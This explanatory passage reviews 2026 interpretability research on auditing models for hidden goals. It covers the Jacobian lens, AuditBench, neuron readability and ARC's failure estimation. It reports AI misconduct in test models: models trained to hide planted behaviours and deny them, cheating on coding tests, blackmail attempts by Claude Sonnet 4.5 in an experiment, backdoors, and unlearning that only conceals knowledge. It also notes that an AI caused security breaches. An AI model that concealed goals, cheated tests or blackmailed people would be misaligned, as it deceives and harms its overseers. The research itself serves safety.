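The Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a list of words instead of an explanation. Its averaged table of effects, *J*, covers the final layer at the same position and all later ones, across 1,000 prompts. Researchers multiply an activation *h* by *J* and score every word with the model's own output weights *U*:

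word scores = *U* · norm(*Jh*)

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Suppose *h* is (2, 1), and the output weights are (1, 0) for "recipe" and (0, 1) for "reward". An older method, the logit lens, applies these weights directly to *h*, so "recipe" scores 2 and "reward" scores 1. If *J* has the rows (0, 1) and (3, 0), then *Jh* is (1, 6), so before rescaling "recipe" scores 1 and "reward" scores 6. Multiplying by *J* matters because the same numbers can represent different things at different layers.

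For the model from the auditing game, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" just as the model began to answer. Both words appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a version of the model without the hidden motive. The logit lens showed neither word. However, the researchers knew which words to count, and the lists were mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who noticed "reward" and "bias" would still have to work out how they were connected.

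The lens also picked out words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even when the request was ordinary. But these words were already prominent after the model had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect what it had read rather than what it intended to do.

At least some of the lens's words correspond to activations that affect behaviour. When researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include an independent replication, on an open model, of some of the paper's findings.

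The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its developers do not claim that it would show all harmful reasoning. They suggest that a well-practised bad habit might run automatically, much as people do familiar things without thinking. The J++ lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in October also filters out spurious words and uses a more accurate way of calculating the Jacobians, taken from another version called the R-lens. But following a model's reasoning more reliably would not necessarily expose its hidden goals.

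### How the tools compare

Testing tools on a single model cannot show which ones work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 test models from a Llama model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each model its behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

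| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped with some of the easiest models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the investigator did slightly worse with them on versions given the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

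A tool could also find good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated by writing code to fit specific test cases. A sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating. A more capable investigator might have done better.

AuditBench appeared in February 2026, before natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, so it did not test either. It is also not fully independent of the tools' developers, since Marks worked on AuditBench, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

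### What a failed audit can show

All these goals and behaviours were planted, which may make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a goal that developed during ordinary training could be more diffuse. Detection also depends on how a behaviour is planted. The best tool found over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. When models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

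An audit that finds no hidden goal is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their audit finds such a goal 15% of the time when one exists and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. Repeating the audit would help, unless every attempt misses the goal for the same reason, such as reading the wrong layer. A verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words.

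These results gave researchers reason to expect that interpretability could detect some hidden goals, at least in test models, but not that it could certify that a model has none. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in pre-release audits, mainly to suggest hypotheses that researchers then check by other means. This is much less than the reliable audits Olah hoped for in 2019.

None of these experiments replaced a hidden goal, either. The nearest attempt, the edit from reward to penalty, changed what Opus took to be rewarded in one prompt, which is closer to changing a belief than a goal. When the explanations did point to a repair, as with the Russian answers, they led researchers to faulty training data that developers could correct before retraining.

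## Is full reverse-engineering still worth pursuing?

Some researchers kept pursuing full reverse-engineering after Google DeepMind's team gave it up, partly because a nearly complete account of a network could rule out a hidden goal, which an audit could not. Critics doubted that anyone could produce such an account, or that more years of work would bring it much closer.

### The case for continuing

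In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like an MRI scan for AI that would very probably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct any problem, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years.

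Amodei feared that this might come too late, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic was aiming for the nearer goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is weaker than full reverse-engineering, but Amodei expected progress to come from mechanistic research, including automated searches for the millions of circuits he thought a model might contain.

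Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a forum post giving his personal view. He compared behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, since each test gives a little information and the results together can be misleading. He compared understanding a network's mechanisms to using a debugger, which lets the programmer look inside the running program and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thought this understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a scheming model acts like an honest one.

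He also expected general understanding to outlast tools fitted to current models, because future AI will probably be very different. Developers who know why an alignment method works can better judge which changes would make it fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works and can't tell when it will break again. This is a good reason to want understanding, but it assumes that what researchers learn from today's networks will apply to later ones. The evidence for that is mixed, since even small networks trained on the same sums can learn different algorithms.

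Google DeepMind's team wanted ambitious work to show results on practical tasks too. Gao preferred to measure understanding directly, for example by replacing a network's activations with the values an explanation predicts and checking whether the network still performs well. He wrote that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now. He took the zero scores as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, though they also show how incomplete current explanations are.

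### The case against

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain their own choices, and Hendrycks and Hiscott saw no reason to assume that a model's reasoning follows steps people can understand.

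They also argued that an explanation short enough for people to use would leave out too much. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Much of that complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases where a system is dangerous.

Their other argument was the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
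- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but on another dataset it responded to quite different sentences.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to receive fewer resources. They preferred representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped Zou and colleagues develop.

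Chris Potts of Stanford University answers both kinds of criticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also lists practical successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find a record-setting image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for some language models. These successes made AI more capable rather than safer.

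The argument about length is weaker than it looks. Olah had imagined an explanation as long as the core of an operating system, but nobody would need to hold it all in their head, just as engineers can work on a huge program by looking up the parts they need. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a safety guarantee depends on the parts that an explanation leaves out.

### What would count as full understanding?

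A commenter on Gao's post pressed this point by asking what the goal was. If it was for one person to be able to answer any question about an AI, the commenter thought it was unattainable, because an AI contains far more detail than a person can hold. Having plenty of time to look things up would not solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated it.

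The goal could instead be answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter had become less hopeful about this because networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, and some attention heads work against the answer that others support. They also questioned why research with this reduced goal should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. They still liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them more likely to work on future systems, but objected mainly to promoting a goal that was probably impossible.

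Another commenter defended the research on the grounds that many pragmatic methods find a sign of bad behaviour and then change the model until the sign disappears, which can teach the model to hide the behaviour. Full understanding might let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder to fool. The commenter thought a project was promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results looked very limited now. By that standard, small models are a reasonable place to start, but the work may come too late for the systems that worried Amodei.

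### Training networks that are easier to read

An alternative to explaining ordinary networks is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with an ordinary network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many neurons.

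The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. At that level, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

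The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly outputs two closing brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model outputs only one. Gao and colleagues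 predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and then confirmed it in the whole model. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Gao wanted ambitious research to produce this kind of result, in which understanding the mechanism reveals a fault that the original examples had not.

Later work looked beyond hand-picked circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have understandable roles on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

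Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The largest open models have over a trillion parameters, at least 10,000 times as many. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to be efficient enough to compete with the most advanced models. They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which was released in 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger models.

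The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. In principle, developers could use this method to study a narrow subject, such as deception, in an existing model. So far, the team has tried it on a four-layer model and two simple tasks.

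### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts with an ordinary network and tries to divide its weights into simple parts. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, but as Goodfire explains, reading a model's activations does not directly explain the computation that produced them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix of weights as a sum:

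*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part, or subcomponent, reads one direction *v* in its input *x* and writes another direction *u*, contributing (*v*·*x*)*u* to the output. The remainder, Δ, should be small. For example, if *W* has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −2), it is the sum of one part with *v* = (1, 1) and *u* = (1, 0) and another with *v* = (1, −1) and *u* = (0, 2). For the input (3, 3), the first part contributes (6, 0) and the second contributes nothing, so removing the second wouldn't change the output.

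The method looks for a set of parts in the model, only a few of which are needed at a time. A second network predicts which parts are needed for each token, and training rewards it for choosing few. The training program then weakens or removes the other parts and checks that the model's output stays the same. Some of these removals are random, and for others the program searches for the combination that changes the output most.

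Without this strict test, the method could invent a separate part for every training example, which produced the right output for that example and was switched off for the rest. Together, these parts would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining it. They would fail the test, because switching on one example's part would disturb the answers to others. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post had asked whether researchers might explain a model on every small set of inputs and still have no explanation of the whole. Bushnaq and colleagues want parts that pass the test so that explanations of single examples can add up to an explanation of the whole model.

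They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million parameters outside its input and output vocabulary. About 10,000 of the resulting parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Some represented attention patterns spread over several heads, which had been hard to explain with earlier methods. They also edited one part by hand to change the model's predictions of emoticons, which is much simpler than editing a goal.

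The table shows how well the model worked with different parts switched on. "Training recovered" is how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts of the weights in use | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The others weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
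| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The short explanations therefore still lose much of what the model learned. They also fail when the program searches harder for supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does harm. After 20 steps of searching, the outputs of the original and altered models differed by 0.83 on a standard measure, but after 320 steps they differed by 40.2. Some combinations of these parts must therefore matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how strict the test needs to be and have not yet explained how the parts interact inside neurons.

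In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team said the approach was "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. That is still unproven, since a trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times as large as the one they studied. But the work was a substantial advance, because earlier versions of the method had mainly worked on toy models.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

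The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, wants to use a network's structure to calculate how often it will fail. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan from his own point of view:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it forms in the network.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that estimates how the network behaves.
3. Combine the program with a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
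4. Train the network to make that probability acceptably small.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a neuron takes two independent random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies them by weights of 3 and 4, and adds the results. The sum has a standard deviation of 5, so the chance that it exceeds 30 is about one in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a case, but anyone who knows the weights can calculate its probability without running a test.

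This is much harder in a network with many layers, because neurons affect one another. Winer notes that no single neuron can be deceptive, but deception could still result from how neurons work together. ARC therefore tries to divide a calculation into simple parts whose errors should be unrelated. Its researchers also do not assume that a model's unobserved behaviour resembles what they have observed, since a deceptive model could exploit that assumption.

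The plan avoids one objection to full reverse-engineering, because a program uses the network's structure and people don't have to hold it in their heads. But it is further from practical use than either of the other approaches. One of ARC's best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons more efficiently than running them on random inputs. These perceptrons have random weights, so they have not learned anything, and the algorithm's accuracy is averaged over many of them. Frontier models differ in kind as well as size, because they are transformers with trained weights. Winer lists transformers among the possible next steps. ARC also needs a way to describe real users' inputs and a precise definition of the behaviour it wants.

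### Where the 2027 target stands

In early December 2026, published methods were still well short of detecting most problems reliably. Even in Anthropic's auditing game, AI investigators without the training data usually missed the planted motive. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in October that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton has no obvious reason to belittle the field, since ARC is pursuing one of the more ambitious programmes.

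Anthropic's "by 2027" deadline was less than a month away if it meant the start of the year, or about a year away if it meant the end. Meeting even the later deadline would require a far larger advance than any in 2026. Amodei's bet on a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years runs until 2030 to 2035, so it is still open.

Developers therefore cannot count on full reverse-engineering to make the next few generations of models safe. That is a strong reason for most safety researchers to work on other methods, but a weaker reason to abandon the research, because the programmes still pursuing it have produced explanations that pass harder tests than those of 2022. Interest in such work was also growing in late 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman,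 OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's claim that ordinary neurons are readable after all.

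## Were individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts. But an autoencoder is a second network that loses some of the original network's information, and retraining it produces a different list of latents. In 2026 several teams went back to the neurons and found many of them much easier to understand than expected. If they are right, researchers may not need to build a dictionary of a network's parts, because the neurons already form a fixed and complete list, and using them leaves no reconstruction error.

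### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

In most recent language models, the neurons in the MLPs are gated. Each one reads the residual stream *x* along two directions, *g* and *u*, and multiplies the results to get its activation:

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first reading therefore acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second reading determines the sign of the activation. The neuron then adds *aw* to the residual stream, where *w* is a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. Suppose *w* is (2, −1):

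| Gate reading | Second reading | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.96 | (3.93, −1.96) |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.96 | (−3.93, 1.96) |
| −4 | 0.5 | −0.04 | (−0.07, 0.04) |

The neuron can only push the stream along one line, forwards or backwards, by an amount that depends on the input. Positive and negative activations have opposite effects and can occur on quite different text, so researchers often study the two signs, called poles, separately.

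### Small circuits made of neurons

Many researchers thought circuits made of neurons would be far larger than circuits made of latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do".

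The team ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons kept) / (preference of the whole model − preference with no neurons kept)

If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with no neurons kept and 3.6 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. The team also ran the reverse test, holding only the circuit's neurons fixed, to check that the preference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of latents needed to be about as large.

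Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used an MLP's output, in which each number sums contributions from thousands of neurons. Using the neurons' separate activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. As with some earlier successes of autoencoder probes, a weak baseline had exaggerated the autoencoders' advantage.

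The researchers also repeated Anthropic's work on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. When the team suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

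Some of the neurons matched their groups only loosely. One in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responded to words ending in "un". The circuits were also more complex than their neuron counts suggest. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections between the top 1,000 neurons for faithfulness to stay above 80%. They acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still had too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

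### Rereading the original evidence

Cammarata made a much broader claim in October 2026. He had co-written "Zoom In", the 2020 paper that introduced superposition through a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. There, a neuron for cars connected to several neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now reported that no later neuron uses that combination, and he attributed the circuit to ordinary generalisation and composition. He had seen no other example of this kind and knew of none that had been published.

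InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to be further evidence, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements that later researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The size of the model and the training data stayed the same, but he could now easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer.

He also trained versions that differed in size by up to 300 times, and found all of them broadly readable. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been much harder to read. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, so a small network might have one neuron for all cars where a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not have to produce unreadable mixtures, at least in image classifiers.

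Cammarata gave rougher figures for language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI had classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure. He attributed the difference to better tools and newer models.

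### What counts as one job?

The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One of Cammarata's neurons responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Researchers who include the weaker activations may therefore find several jobs for the neuron instead of one. Cammarata said that when he counted only strong activations in small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He also warned that tools can make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only earlier text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

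Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look cleaner. A neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two successes, because each of its poles has a single meaning. This is reasonable if researchers always check the sign, but it does not mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination is therefore not arbitrary, but someone monitoring the finished model still has to work out which meaning applies, and may not have the earlier versions of the model needed to explain the link. People can also find some connection between almost any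 two concepts if they try hard enough, so testing whether a neuron's meanings are related requires more than a plausible explanation.

Cammarata called his essay a working hypothesis and did not want researchers to treat the percentages as precise. He thought the reason concepts share a neuron mattered much more than exactly how many neurons represent only one concept.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

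His colleagues at Goodfire published more formal tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP in such a model is divided into groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the team removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts the router chose, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

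In the earlier example, where loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), even a 2.9% rise in loss would make the model perform like one trained with about 56% as much computing power. Still, the result suggests that researchers can learn most of what the neurons do from their strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

The team then grouped each neuron's activations into modes by what caused the neuron to activate and how later neurons used its output. This let them recognise when a neuron played a single role across text that looked varied. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But a Colorado neuron, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes, and the team accepted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

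AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the neuron undid 73% of the damage that removing it had caused, out of the damage that it was possible to undo.
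- **Writing new text.** The model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the least impressive of these, because most random text has nothing to do with a neuron's subject. AxBench's detection test used harder examples. Simulation is more demanding, since it uses the description to predict when the neuron activates and how strongly, and wrong predictions make the model perform worse. Writing new text from the description is also a useful check. If the description only summarised an accidental pattern in the examples, the new text would be unlikely to activate the neuron more strongly than any of them.

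### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. Later that month, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep on every token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models had so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in every family of dense models, which have no separate experts:

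| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The Goodfire test had also left out one expert that processes every token. Once inneratom-ai counted it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed from about 18% to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the researchers found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

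These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the researchers planned to test separately. But they show that readable neurons do not solve the problem of scale, since a full account of one token in the largest Gemma model could involve 286,000 neurons. Explaining a particular behaviour may take far fewer, as the 200 neurons for choosing a verb suggest, but most safety questions are about more complicated behaviour.

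### What neurons write

Researchers have usually interpreted a neuron by looking at the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argued that this can make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Their work, done in Anthropic's Fellows programme, used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

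One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on questions about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

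This measure differs from Cammarata's. The John neuron activates on unrelated subjects, so anyone who sees it activate still needs the context to know which subject the model is processing. The lens may also miss a second concept that can't be expressed in a single token.

Shone and Dunlap examined two other reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons. One was that each layer might represent the same concept differently. But when they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The other was that facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They agreed that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that most of these neurons represented related concepts. People may therefore be able to read how a model recalls a fact even though they cannot point to one place where it is stored.

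### Superposition outside the neurons

A network can have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer, but not in the neurons. The stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers at each position, so the directions they write in cannot all be at right angles to one another.

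Linsefors thinks superposition everywhere would produce too much noise from interference. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but this would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also points to Goodfire's method for splitting up a network's weights, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the network had packed many separate computations into each neuron, the method might have found more parts than neurons. But that evidence comes from a small model, and the method may have missed some parts.

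This view fits the earlier research better than it may seem to. In their main experiments, Elhage and colleagues had a network compress features into a short list of numbers. This list was more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons, because the network applied no ReLU to it. So they could be right that networks store features in overlapping directions, even if others were wrong to conclude that the neurons were unreadable. Probes and steering vectors would still have to deal with the overlap, since they usually work on the residual stream.

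### Using neurons for safety work

If neurons are readable, they might also help with the tasks on which sparse autoencoders disappointed. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treated neurons as steering vectors that the context switches on. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on what activated each neuron and what it added. This required no new training or labelled examples.

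These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as methods that need training. These results are encouraging for developers who have no labelled data, the case where people had hoped autoencoders would be most useful.

Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, to help an auditor find behaviour that researchers had planted. Some of the models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue. Others misbehaved widely after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped reveal the planted behaviour, but, as with activation oracles, it requires a clean earlier copy of the model.

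They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A behavioural test might show only that such a model gives wrong answers, but looking at its neurons gave the researchers a reason to doubt that the knowledge was gone.

### OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire

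According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Altman and other leaders spoke with the startup several times. Some of the talks took place in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

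On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more limited arrangement. Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, where Arora and colleagues studied neuron circuits, would evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

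Goodfire also has a possible conflict of interest, because it is assessing OpenAI, which considered buying it. OpenAI set out rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire shows that developers want tools for investigating their models, but it is not evidence that reading neurons can reveal why a model misbehaved.

### From readable neurons to a known goal

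The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised the Goodfire research but compared it with one of the field's original purposes, anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone observed it. Researchers describe neurons using the text they have. If a model behaves differently in situations that this text does not cover, the descriptions may miss what matters, however well they predict the neurons' usual activations. The tests of sparsity have a similar weakness, because they average the loss over many tokens. Removing weak activations could disable a rare but important behaviour while hardly changing that average.

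Even accurate descriptions of neurons may not show what a model is pursuing. Shone and Dunlap found that new behaviour in fine-tuned models reused functions that neurons already had. A model that learns to deceive its users might therefore use neurons for secrecy, persuasion and other people's beliefs, which an honest model also needs to understand a novel or explain a fraud. An auditor could describe each of these neurons correctly and end up with the same list for both models.

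The difference would lie in when the neurons activate and how they work together to favour one outcome over another. Arora and colleagues could recognise the circuit for the capital of Texas because they already knew the steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would have to discover both the goal and the steps from it to the model's actions, possibly across thousands of neurons and many passes through the network.
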